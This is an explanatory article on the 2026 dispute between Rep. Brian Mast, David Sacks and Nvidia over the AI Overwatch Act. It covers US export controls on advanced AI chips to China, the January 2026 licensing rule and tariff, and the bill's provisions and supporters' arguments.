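# Brian Mast against David Sacks and Nvidia: the dispute over the AI Overwatch Act

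## How the United States controls AI chip exports, and what changed before the dispute

The AI Overwatch Act is a bill that would give the United States Congress a say in exports of advanced AI chips to China and other countries that the US government considers adversaries. Brian Mast, a Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in December 2025. In January 2026 he argued publicly over it with David Sacks and with Nvidia, the American company that leads the design of AI chips. Sacks, informally titled the White House "AI and crypto czar", was the adviser who led President Trump's policy on both subjects and had put forward the theory behind the administration's willingness to sell chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also publicly opposed the bill.

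The dispute was about export controls that the executive branch runs largely on its own. U.S. policy on chip exports to China had changed direction several times in the nine months before it.

### What AI chips do and why China wants American ones

An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that sits in a data centre and performs many calculations at once. Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare, that developers need these chips for training, which builds a model from vast amounts of data, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users.

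American companies, chiefly Nvidia and AMD, design the best AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and American, Japanese and Dutch companies supply the machines for making advanced chips. Chinese chipmakers trail in design, but their larger problem is that they cannot make enough advanced chips for China's own AI companies.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the gap in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). It put China's 2025 output of AI chips at 1 to 4 percent of American production. It also found that Nvidia's H200, a 2024 chip, had about 32 percent more processing power than the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C, and could move data to and from memory 50 percent faster. IFP was warning against the sales, and its output figure is an estimate that assumes the United States and its allies keep withholding chipmaking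 equipment from China. But Khawam describes the same shortage and cites Chinese AI scientists who complain of it.

### How an export licence works

AI chips are "dual-use" goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over exports of such goods, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the controls. BIS keeps a list of controlled products and sets out which destinations require an export licence, which is government permission to send a product to a given buyer abroad. The controls can apply even to chips made in Taiwan, because they cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal share of American content, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a briefing by Congress's research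 staff.

A company that wants to ship a controlled chip applies to BIS and describes the product, the buyer and the intended use. BIS and other agencies review the application, then approve or refuse it.

Much depends on the policy officials use to review a license application. Until January 2026, BIS applied a "presumption of denial" to chips of the H200's class bound for China, which meant that officials would refuse unless the applicant gave them a reason not to. BIS made clear in 2023 that it could still consider and approve individual cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Some lawyers nevertheless regarded the presumption as a bar in practice. Under "case-by-case review", officials start with no presumed answer but can still refuse.

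BIS can switch from one policy to the other quickly because the 2018 law lets it issue a final rule without first publishing a draft or inviting comments. Congress receives an annual report on licensing, but BIS does not have to notify it before approving a particular sale of AI chips to China. Mast's bill would require that notice.

### Measuring a chip's power

To decide which chips need a licence, BIS relies mainly on a number called total processing performance. It set out the present formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette:

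total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"MacTOPS" is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps that a chip can perform each second at its theoretical peak. The formula doubles it because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Manufacturers therefore usually print the doubled figure on datasheets, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops, for the kind of arithmetic AI mostly uses). Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to handle, so most AI chips have a different speed for each length, and BIS uses the combination of speed and length that gives the highest score.

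In practice, a chip's score is its advertised speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16, or 4,800. A chip that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers gets the same score. Under the 2023 rule, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to bring a chip under the strictest category of control.

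Applied to the speeds that IFP lists, the formula gives these results for Nvidia's chips:

| Chip | Generation | Trillions of operations per second | Bit length | Total processing performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 296 | 8 | 2,368 |
| H200 | Hopper | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| GB200 | Blackwell | 10,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| GB300 | Blackwell | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |

MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025), a research note from the Japanese bank, has matching figures for the H20 and H200, about 2,400 and 15,800. By this measure, the H200 is nearly seven times as powerful as the H20, and the GB300 is nearly four times as powerful as the H200.

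The second of those ratios somewhat overstates Blackwell's advantage, because Hopper chips cannot calculate with 4-bit numbers, and IFP found in late 2025 that leading developers were still doing most of their training with longer numbers. On 8-bit numbers, both Blackwell chips perform 5,000 trillion operations a second, about two and a half times the H200's speed.

Regulators also use performance density and memory bandwidth. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS used it in 2023 to control some chips whose total processing performance was below 4,800. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory, in gigabytes per second. It matters most for inference, where a processor often spends its time waiting for data. Dividing IFP's figures for eight-chip servers by eight gives about 4,800 gigabytes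 per second for each H200 and 8,000 for each Blackwell.

### The reversals of 2025

Manufacturers can respond to a numerical limit by designing chips that fall just below it. When BIS restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 in October 2022, Nvidia made slower versions for China, the A800 and H800. BIS restricted those too in late 2023, and Nvidia then made the H20. Its performance score of 2,368 was just below 2,400, one of the lower thresholds in the new rule.

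The second Trump administration changed its policy on Nvidia's H20 chip more than once in 2025. In April it halted sales by telling Nvidia that the chip now needed a licence. In July it announced that sales could resume. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS approved the H20 and a comparable AMD chip, the MI308, in August on terms that gave the US government 15 percent of the proceeds. Some former officials objected that the United States had until then refused to negotiate national security controls in exchange for trade concessions or revenue. The Chinese government raised security concerns about the H20 and told Chinese companies not to buy it.

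The administration still did not allow Nvidia to sell Blackwell chips to China. Nvidia had been planning a less powerful Blackwell chip for that market, the B30A, with about half the performance of its top chip, but in November 2025 the administration decided not to allow its export.

Congress was meanwhile considering the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which would have made chipmakers offer advanced AI chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. According to the Congressional Research Service, a Senate amendment with the same purpose would have required exporters to certify that American buyers had a right of first refusal, that the sale would leave no backlog of American orders, and that the foreign buyer was getting no better price or terms. Exporters would also have had to certify that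 the foreign buyer would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside its home market.

The GAIN AI Act passed the Senate as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, to which members often attach measures that might not pass alone. Khawam reports that negotiators dropped it from the final text in December 2025, after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. The act would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before Chinese ones. It would not have banned any sale to China outright, but it could have had much the same effect as a ban when chips were scarce.

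On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The chip has nearly seven times the processing performance of the H20, whose sales the administration had stopped eight months earlier. Trump said the United States would take 25 percent in return, without specifying of what sum, and that the same approach would apply to AMD, Intel and other companies. The White House then explained that the chips would go from the factories in Taiwan to the United States, where the government would collect its share as a tariff on arrival and the chips would undergo a security review before going to China.

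### The January rule

BIS turned the announcement into regulation on 13 January 2026. Its rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect two days later and moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 and AMD's competing MI325X meet these limits, while the Blackwell chips in the table exceed both. The chip must also have been on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so a manufacturer cannot use this route for a new chip designed to fit under the limits.

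The exporter must then certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips or take up factory capacity that would otherwise go to similar or better chips for American users. The quantity of a given chip that goes to China and Macau also may not exceed 50 percent of the quantity sold for use in the United States. BIS measures quantity as the total processing performance of all the chips shipped, but for a single model the result is the same as counting units. If American customers had bought a million H200s, China and Macau could receive up to 500,000. The American total runs from the chip's first commercial shipment to the date of the licence application, so the allowance grows as American sales continue.

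The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, nor for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Because a data centre can rent out its computing power over the internet, BIS also sets conditions on remote use. The buyer must have "know your customer" procedures to check who is renting the chips and for what purpose. The exporter must list any intended remote users who are based in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or whose parent company is. A buyer that sells cloud computing needs BIS's agreement to pass on the weights of a model trained on the chips (the numbers that make up the finished model) to anyone the application did not disclose. The application must also describe the site's physical security.

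Finally, an independent laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than stated in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and hold no financial stake in the sale.

The presumption of denial still applies to applications that lack these certifications, to shipments to China directly from a third country, and to exports to Chinese-owned companies outside China. BIS reserved the right to check the certifications by any method it thought appropriate. It expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

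### The 25 percent tariff

Trump imposed the government's share of the money separately from the BIS rule, in a 14 January proclamation titled *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows a president to restrict imports that threaten national security.

The tariff is 25 percent of the value of the imported chips, and it applies to very few products. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), it covers two performance ranges. The first, which fits the H200, is a total processing performance of 14,000 to 17,500 and a memory bandwidth of 4,500 to 5,000 gigabytes per second. The second, which evidently fits the MI325X, is a total processing performance of around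 21,000. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products and public bodies are exempt, so the tariff applies mainly to chips imported for re-export.

An H200 made in Taiwan can qualify for case-by-case review only if it passes through an American laboratory on its way to China, and it incurs the tariff when it enters the United States. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they later export, under a procedure called drawback, but the proclamation rules that out for these chips.

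The government may have used an import tariff because the law bars it from charging for the exports more directly. The Export Control Reform Act forbids charging any fee "in connection with" a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The Congressional Research Service considers it debatable whether an import tariff avoids the ban on fees. Opponents can point out that the tariff and the rule appeared together and cover the same chips. Defenders can reply that a company could escape the tariff by making its China-bound chips in the United States. As of March 2026, the Service had found no court decision interpreting the ban on fees.

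Trump signed the proclamation a few hours after Mast's committee finished a hearing on AI competition with China. A week later, the committee voted on Mast's bill.

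## What the AI Overwatch Act would do

The bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 21 January 2026 was stricter than the one Mast had introduced on 18 December 2025. Both versions would require BIS to notify Congress before approving a sale of H200s to China, and would give Congress time to pass a measure against the sale. The January version would also ban sales of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips to China outright.

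### The two versions

The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), or H.R. 6875, would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Mast introduced this text in December 2025 with six fellow Republicans. "Overwatch" is an acronym from a longer official name about overseeing exports of weaponisable technology to high-risk buyers.

At the markup, where members amend a bill and vote on it, the committee considered a replacement for the whole text of Mast's bill. The agenda in Hill Heat's *Markup of H.R. 4368, to authorize the Caribbean Basin Security Initiative* (2026) lists the bill with "ANS", for "amendment in the nature of a substitute". Khawam describes the substitute's main provisions, which reappear with exact numbers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Mast offered that amendment to the annual defence bill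 in June.

Both versions apply to sales to "countries of concern". The December text named China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The substitute dropped Venezuela but let the secretary of state add any other country on an existing US list of arms-embargoed states.

The licence requirement would depend on who the buyer is as well as where the chips go. Under either version, BIS would have to require a licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters in a country of concern. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would therefore need one. BIS also could not issue a general licence, which would permit a whole class of sales at once. But the requirement covers only exports and transfers of the chips themselves, so the bill would not require a licence if a Chinese company rented computing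 power over the internet from a Malaysian-owned data centre.

### Which chips the bill covers

A "covered integrated circuit", or covered chip, is one whose sale to a country of concern BIS would have to report to Congress in advance. The definition takes in chips that BIS already classifies as advanced AI chips and others substantially similar to them. It also takes in any chip that meets one of these tests:

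- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- a total processing performance of at least 2,400, if the performance density is at least 1.6
- a total processing performance of at least 1,600, if the performance density is at least 3.2
- a memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, an interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips) of 1,100 or more, or a total of 1,700 or more for the two together.

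The December text and Mast's June amendment use the same tests. Because these tests would be part of the law, BIS could not exempt a chip from congressional review by rewriting its control list. Both texts exclude chips that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres, such as ordinary gaming cards. The June amendment also excludes central processing units, the general-purpose processors that run most computers.

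The substitute added a second category of chip, the "restricted integrated circuit", which BIS could not license for a country of concern. In the June amendment, a chip is restricted if its total processing performance is at least 21,000, or if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. The January rule also sets its ceiling at 21,000, so Mast and the administration used the same cutoff to separate the H200 from Blackwell.

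The H200 scores 15,832. Nvidia's Hopper chips measure about 814 square millimetres, which gives the H200 a performance density of about 19.4. The H200 falls under both limits and is a covered chip. The GB300 scores 60,000 and is a restricted chip.

The H20 passes under all three processing tests because its score of 2,368 is just below 2,400 and its performance density of about 2.9 is just below 3.2. Khawam concludes that it probably falls outside those tests but that the bandwidth test "may still capture it". The H20's memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the limit of 1,400, so on a plain reading it is a covered chip. The December text already had the bandwidth test, so both versions would cover the H20, but neither would ban it.

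The table shows how each version would treat a sale to China after its initial freeze on licences ends. The last two rows cover hypothetical chips that go on the market after 1 January 2026.

| Chip | Total processing performance | December text | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | Notice to Congress | Notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | Notice to Congress | Notice to Congress |
| GB200 and GB300 | 40,000 and 60,000 | Notice to Congress | BIS must refuse |
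| New chip weaker than the H200 | 10,000 | Notice to Congress | BIS must refuse |
| New chip with the H20's specifications | 2,368 | Notice to Congress | Notice to Congress |

### Example: H200s for a Chinese cloud company

If the bill became law and Nvidia applied, after the freeze ended, to sell 50,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, BIS and the other agencies would review the application as they do now. If they decided to refuse it, Congress would not be involved. If they wanted to approve it, BIS would first have to send the application to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees.

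The notice has to identify the buyer, the type and number of chips, and any conditions on the licence. BIS must also make several certifications to Congress and supply the analysis behind them. In the December text there are three:

- "Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the buyer has not supported China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, directly or indirectly, and will not do so.
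- The sale will not reduce the supply of such chips to Americans.
- The sale will not reduce the American lead over China in total installed computing power.

The June amendment widens the second certification to the whole defence industrial base and adds a fourth, that the sale will not harm national security.

An official might struggle to sign some of these honestly. For a country such as China, whose laws require companies to assist the security services, BIS would have to explain how the licence conditions deal with that threat. The June amendment also requires BIS to certify that the government has no information indicating that the buyer supports the Chinese military. Khawam notes that the Defense Department has identified Tencent, a likely customer, as a "Chinese Military Company". To approve a sale to Tencent, BIS would have to make a certification that seems to contradict the Defense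 Department's finding.

The certification about computing power is demanding too. Read literally, it might rule out every sale, because any chip sold to China narrows the American lead a little. BIS could argue that 50,000 chips make no meaningful difference. Neither text sets a penalty for a poor certification or provides a way to challenge one in court, so an administration determined to sell could probably sign all of them and leave Congress to respond.

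BIS must wait 30 days after the committees receive the notice before it can issue the licence. The substitute lengthens the wait to 60 days for notices sent in the summer, because Congress is away for much of it. The June amendment defines this period as 10 July to 7 September.

If Congress does nothing during the wait, BIS can issue the licence. To stop the sale, Congress has to enact a joint resolution. Both chambers must pass it, and the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto. A president who had approved the sale would presumably veto the resolution.

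Congress would have little time to block a sale during the 30-day wait. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a measure. If he used them all, the House and Senate would have fewer than 20 days to pass the resolution and override a veto. Congress could still pass a law against the sale after the wait, but Nvidia might have shipped the chips by then.

The summer extension only partly solves this problem. The June amendment requires BIS to give 60 days' notice in summer, but the clause barring BIS from issuing the licence still covers only resolutions enacted within 30 days. A resolution enacted on the 45th day would fall outside that clause, although it would be law and could itself forbid the export.

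Mast also changed the rules for bringing a resolution to a vote. The December text borrowed a fast-track procedure from arms-sales law, which lets senators force a vote on a resolution even if a committee has not acted on it. By June he had replaced the fast track with a provision that limited what a resolution could disclose about the licence to the quantity and type of chips and the buyer. The limit may protect companies' commercial secrets, but without the fast track, opponents of a sale would depend more on congressional leaders to schedule a vote within 30 days.

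The Senate's companion bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*, has the same tests for covered and restricted chips and the same 30- and 60-day waits, but no clause on joint resolutions. Under that version, Congress would receive the notice and have time to react, but it would have to pass an ordinary law to stop a sale.

### Why a committee could not block a sale

Some news coverage described the committees as having more power than this. Reuters reported in *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026), published on the day of the vote, that the two committees would have 30 days to review licences and "potentially block" them. Tom's Hardware reported in *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* that sales would need approval from Congress, which would have "veto power".

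Neither description matches the bill's text. The committees receive the notice, and their members can question officials, publicise their objections and draft a resolution, but a committee vote cannot stop the licence. A sale does not need the approval of Congress either, because the licence can go ahead if Congress does not act. In arms sales, the State Department by custom usually waits when a senior committee member objects, but Khawam points out that the bill does not make that custom law.

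The December text arguably gave a House committee more power to protect a sale than to stop one, because the House fast track applied only after the committee had sent a resolution blocking the sale to the full chamber. A committee that favoured the sale could keep the resolution off the fast track by not acting on it.

### Example: a Blackwell chip

If Nvidia had applied to sell the same company GB300s, which score 60,000, the procedure under the December text would have been the same as for the H200. BIS could have notified the committees, waited 30 days and issued the licence, unless Congress had enacted a resolution in the meantime.

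Under the substitute, BIS has to refuse because the chip's score is above 21,000. It sends Congress no notice, because there is no proposed sale to review. The president cannot waive the ban, even in an emergency. Arms-sales law lets a president skip congressional review in an emergency, but Khawam finds the lack of a waiver here defensible. The ban applies only to adversaries, and he sees no plausible emergency that would require sending them advanced AI chips.

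In the short run, the ban might change little, since the administration was already refusing to let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China. But the administration could reverse that policy on its own, as it did for the H200. Under the substitute, a president who wanted to allow those sales as part of a trade deal would need Congress to change the law or, after a long delay, the agencies to agree to raise the limit.

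### Chips that go on sale after 1 January 2026

The substitute is stricter on new chips than on old ones. A data-centre chip first marketed after 1 January 2026 is restricted if it meets any of the three processing tests for covered chips. For most new chips, this lowers the limit from 21,000 to 4,800 or less.

This rule is meant to stop manufacturers from designing chips to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. Without it, Nvidia could respond to a ban at 21,000 by making a Blackwell chip that scored 20,900. That chip would need only a notice to Congress, and it could be better than the H200 in other ways, such as memory or energy use. The January rule likewise keeps new chips out of case-by-case review.

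Nvidia could seek permission to sell China the H200, but not a new chip with two-thirds of its power. This rule looks odd at first but makes more sense as the H200 ages. The best chip that China can buy from American companies then falls further behind the best that Americans can buy, and no new product can close the gap.

The rule for new chips uses the processing tests but leaves out the bandwidth test, so Khawam's claim that under it "future chips cannot be designed around the rules" is slightly too strong. If Nvidia released a new chip with the H20's specifications, BIS would have to notify Congress before licensing it for China but would not have to refuse the license. A chip with modest processing power and very fast memory can be useful for inference, so manufacturers would still have some reason to design chips that stay under the processing limits.

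### Cancelled licences and a freeze

Both versions of the bill would also cancel every existing BIS licence to sell covered chips to buyers from countries of concern on the day the bill becomes law. That includes H200 licences issued under the January rule, and H20 licences if the bill is read to cover the H20. Buyers would keep chips already delivered, but a company with a licence for 50,000 chips that had shipped only 10,000 would have to stop and apply again. The texts include no grace period for orders in progress.

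BIS would also have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration sends Congress a strategy. The December text called this a "national security strategy" on access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The substitute renamed it the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and broadened it into a plan for the whole government to win what the June amendment calls "the artificial intelligence race". The June amendment also requires BIS to refuse each application within one business day of receipt, so applications could not pile up during the freeze.

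In both texts, the strategy must assess how many AI chips China can make and how capable countries of concern would be in AI if they had only their own chips. It must also determine whether the Chinese Communist Party would slow its efforts to replace American chips if Chinese companies could buy them. Sacks's theory depends on the answer, since he argued that selling chips to China would weaken its incentive to build its own. The administration would have to give Congress a formal answer before it could allow any more sales.

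The bill sets no deadline for the strategy, so the administration would decide how long the freeze lasted. If it sent the strategy on the day the bill became law, BIS could start considering applications two weeks later. With the 30-day wait, the first new H200 licence could come 44 days after enactment, or later if the summer rule applied.

### The lock on the thresholds

Under the December text, BIS could not change the technical limits that define a covered chip until 18 months after it had sent Congress the strategy. The substitute extends this period to 24 months and applies it to restricted chips as well.

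Even then, the December text required BIS to get a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, an existing body of officials from several departments. The substitute would also require BIS to find that the change would not harm national security, consult the two congressional committees at least 30 days beforehand and send them an updated strategy.

Khawam calculates that the lock would "run out the clock" on most of Trump's second term, which ends on 20 January 2029. The 24 months start only when the strategy arrives, and the freeze continues until then, so delay would not help the administration. If the administration sent the strategy after 20 January 2027, the lock would outlast Trump's presidency.

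The lock would stop BIS from loosening or tightening the bill's definitions. BIS would keep its general power under the 2018 law to control other chips, so it could still respond if a new kind of chip fell outside the bill's limits.

The 24-month figure may explain another loose description of the bill. The Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) attributes leading Democrats' support to a new amendment "prohibiting the sale of these chips" to adversaries for two years. But the ban on restricted chips has no expiry date. After two years, BIS could begin the process of changing which chips the ban covers, but it would stay the same unless the agencies agreed on a change.

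### An exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would loosen controls on sales to the rest of the world. American cloud companies sometimes need licences to install advanced chips in their own data centres abroad, even in friendly countries. Both versions of the bill would exempt any company that BIS designates a "trusted United States person". Khawam says providers such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle could qualify, and he thinks the aim is to keep partner countries using American AI technology instead of Chinese technology.

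The exemption has two basic conditions. The company or its subsidiary must keep ownership and control of the chips once they are running, so it could not use the exemption to sell them to a local buyer. The chips also must not go to an excluded country. The December text excluded only countries of concern, but the June amendment excludes every country on the US arms-embargo list, whether or not the secretary of state has designated it a country of concern.

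BIS would have 90 days after enactment to consult the public and write detailed standards. The bill specifies some of them:

- The company must protect the chips against theft, diversion and unauthorised remote access, including when it repairs or disposes of them.
- It may not install more than half of its total computing power outside the United States.
- Owners based in countries of concern may hold no more than 10 percent of it.
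- It must undergo an annual audit or attest each year that it complies.

The standards must also favor chips and components from factories that help revive American chip manufacturing. The June amendment adds "know your customer" checks. BIS would have to consider extending the exemption to companies from allied countries but could decline.

The limit on foreign installation is measured in processing power, not buildings or spending. A company with 600,000 identical chips could install up to 300,000 abroad, and would have to add more at home before it could exceed that number.

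The exemption includes the most powerful chips, because a restricted chip is by definition also a covered chip. A trusted company could therefore install GB300s in a data centre in India, for example, without a licence, while BIS would have to refuse every application to sell the same chips to a Chinese company. The bill requires safeguards against illicit access but does not expressly forbid a trusted company to accept Chinese customers, so the standards that BIS wrote would largely determine whether those customers could rent time on the GB300s.

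## The case made by Brian Mast and the bill's supporters

Mast argued that Congress should review sales of advanced AI chips in the same way it reviews major arms sales. Congress has reviewed those since 1976 because weapons sold abroad can shift the military balance. Mast said that advanced AI chips can shift it too, and that the Chinese companies trying to buy them work with China's armed forces.

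His supporters also argued that American companies should not have to wait for chips while Nvidia fills Chinese orders. Some wanted to go further than the bill and end all AI chip sales to China.

### Chips as military goods

Mast made the argument most fully on 14 January 2026, a week before his committee voted. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing* (2026), he listed the military work that AI supports, including command and control, intelligence, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and nuclear modernisation. He said an advantage in AI can decide "who sees first, who decides first, and who strikes first".

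Mast gave examples the next month in a speech to the Ripon Society, a Republican policy group, which reported it in *Saying America is in an AI Arms Race, Mast Leads Effort* (2026). He described drones that attack in coordinated swarms, analysts who use AI to identify targets and follow supply lines, and enemies who could use it to find gaps in American missile defences. "I would not sell a fighter jet to China," he said, and he wanted the government to think just as seriously before selling advanced chips.

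Mast said that Congress normally should not tell chip companies where to sell. He told his committee that if the chips were only for video games, Huang could sell anybody as many as he wanted. Mast made an exception for AI chips because of their military uses.

He also argued that a lead in AI tends to grow, because developers use AI to improve AI. If he is right, a large sale to China could do lasting damage even if the United States stopped selling a year later.

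Mast saw the quality of Nvidia's products as a reason to control them. He said that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell there freely. FDD Action, an advocacy group linked to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, endorsed the bill in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026). The endorsement cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on AI policy, that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

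Three million chips is far more than the January rule allowed at the time, which Khawam puts at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips. He adds that even this would be about twice what Chinese factories were likely to make in 2026, so the supporters' point also holds at the lower figure.

### The Chinese buyers

Mast's argument also depends on who would receive the chips. At the January hearing, he described Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, three of China's leading AI developers, as contractors for the Chinese Communist Party that were helping to strengthen its military. The Defense Department has designated Alibaba, like Tencent, a Chinese military company, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026), a November press release on licence data that Mast had made public. A designation records the department's view of a company's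 military ties but does not show how the company would use a particular shipment of chips.

In January, Mast said that many chip sales to China were military sales, but not all. By June he no longer made that distinction. According to the transcript in Hudson Institute's *Securing America's AI Advantage* (2026), he compared AI chips in China to a water supply that serves both civilians and soldiers. He pointed to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of combining civilian and military development. When chips go to China for civilian use, he said, "I jump to the conclusion" that the military will use them too.

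These two accounts support different policies. If only some sales help the Chinese military, officials and Congress can try to identify and stop those sales. But if the military can use any computing power in China, that would be an argument for a ban, because no licence condition would keep the chips from the military and BIS could never honestly make the certification about military use that the bill requires.

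The fighter jet comparison has the same problem. Congress reviews arms sales to allies and partners, but the United States has an arms embargo on China and does not sell it fighter jets. Taken literally, Mast's example is an argument against selling China any advanced chips, but his bill applies that logic only to the most powerful ones.

The comparison is a better reply to the claim that Nvidia needs Chinese revenue to pay for research. At the Hudson event, Mast pointed out that selling F-35 fighters to China would also give Lockheed Martin more money for research, yet the United States does not sell them. He accepted that Huang might enter the Chinese market and defeat Huawei. "To me, that doesn't equal that the United States of America wins," he said, because China would then have the computing power it needed.

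Mast disagreed with Sacks and Huang about what counts as winning. They treated Nvidia's share of the Chinese market as an American advantage, while Mast was more worried about what Chinese companies and China's military could do with the chips.

### American buyers first

Demand for advanced chips was high, and FDD Action said that American companies should not have to wait in line for them behind customers in countries of concern.

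The January rule relies on exporters to certify that their sales will not harm American orders, while the bill would require BIS to certify this. A chipmaker that wants the sale has an incentive to conclude that supply is adequate, so the change could matter even though the two tests are similar.

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who led both the GAIN AI Act and the Senate version of Mast's bill, made the same case at the Hudson event. He said chipmakers should meet demand in the United States before selling to China. He was not worried about their revenue, because most of their share prices had done well over the previous year.

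By this argument, a sale to a Chinese company with no link to the military would still be objectionable if it delayed an American company's order. If manufacturers could make enough chips for everyone, this argument would no longer be a reason to refuse a sale, but the military argument still would be.

### Mast's answer to the charge of disloyalty

Mast, an ally of Trump, was proposing to limit what Trump could do. On 15 January Sacks shared a post on X saying the bill would handicap the president, and commented, "Correct." Mast told Axios (2026) that his job "is not to be a yes-man to David Sacks" or to Huang. He said he would give the president "the most sound advice that I can".

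Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that Mast took the same position in his reply to Sacks on X. He wrote that Sacks was free to advise Trump to sell H200s to China, but "I advise the opposite." Mast presented the dispute as one between two people advising the president, although his bill would do more than offer advice. This framing let him oppose the policy without attacking Trump.

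Mast also presented the bill as a continuation of Trump's policies. He said the American lead had grown after Trump blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking tools to China in 2019. In his Ripon Society speech, he quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on the military importance of AI. At the markup, he said his substitute text drew partly on "technical assistance" from the administration. Agencies often give Congress such drafting help on bills they do not support, so the assistance was not an endorsement.

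After the vote, the House Foreign Affairs Committee said in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) that the bill "codifies important national security requirements" in the January rule. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican on the committee, rejected the label "anti Trump", according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). He said the bill carried out the president's plan for American companies to lead.

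These claims are partly right. The bill would write into law safeguards similar to those in the January rule, along with the administration's refusal to sell Blackwell chips to China. But Trump had decided to allow H200 exports, and the bill would cancel the licences already issued and make new ones harder to get.

Some supporters blurred this difference. West (2026) argued for the bill in *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, written for Heritage Action, a conservative advocacy group. He wrote that the bill would write into law Trump's prohibition on selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its H200 chips, and Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. But Trump had approved H200 sales five months earlier, and the bill would still permit them after review.

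Mast was much harsher towards Nvidia than towards the White House. On 17 January he addressed Huang in a post on X, tagging Nvidia because Huang had no account there. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, quotes him accusing Huang and his "paid minions" of fighting to sell millions of chips to Chinese military companies. "Paid minions" referred to influencers who had attacked the bill. Mast ended by challenging Huang to debate "the actual facts" "anytime, anywhere".

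### Who backed the bill, and why

The bill's first supporters were Republicans with responsibility for China, intelligence or export controls. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance* (2025) lists six original cosponsors, including John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China; Rick Crawford, who chairs the intelligence committee; and Bill Huizenga, whose subcommittee oversees export controls. By the markup, 15 Republicans and no Democrats had joined Mast.

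Most of these members gave military reasons. Moolenaar said Congress had a responsibility to ensure that American chips did not help China's military or its surveillance of its own people, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). FDD Action and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, also supported the bill mainly on national security grounds.

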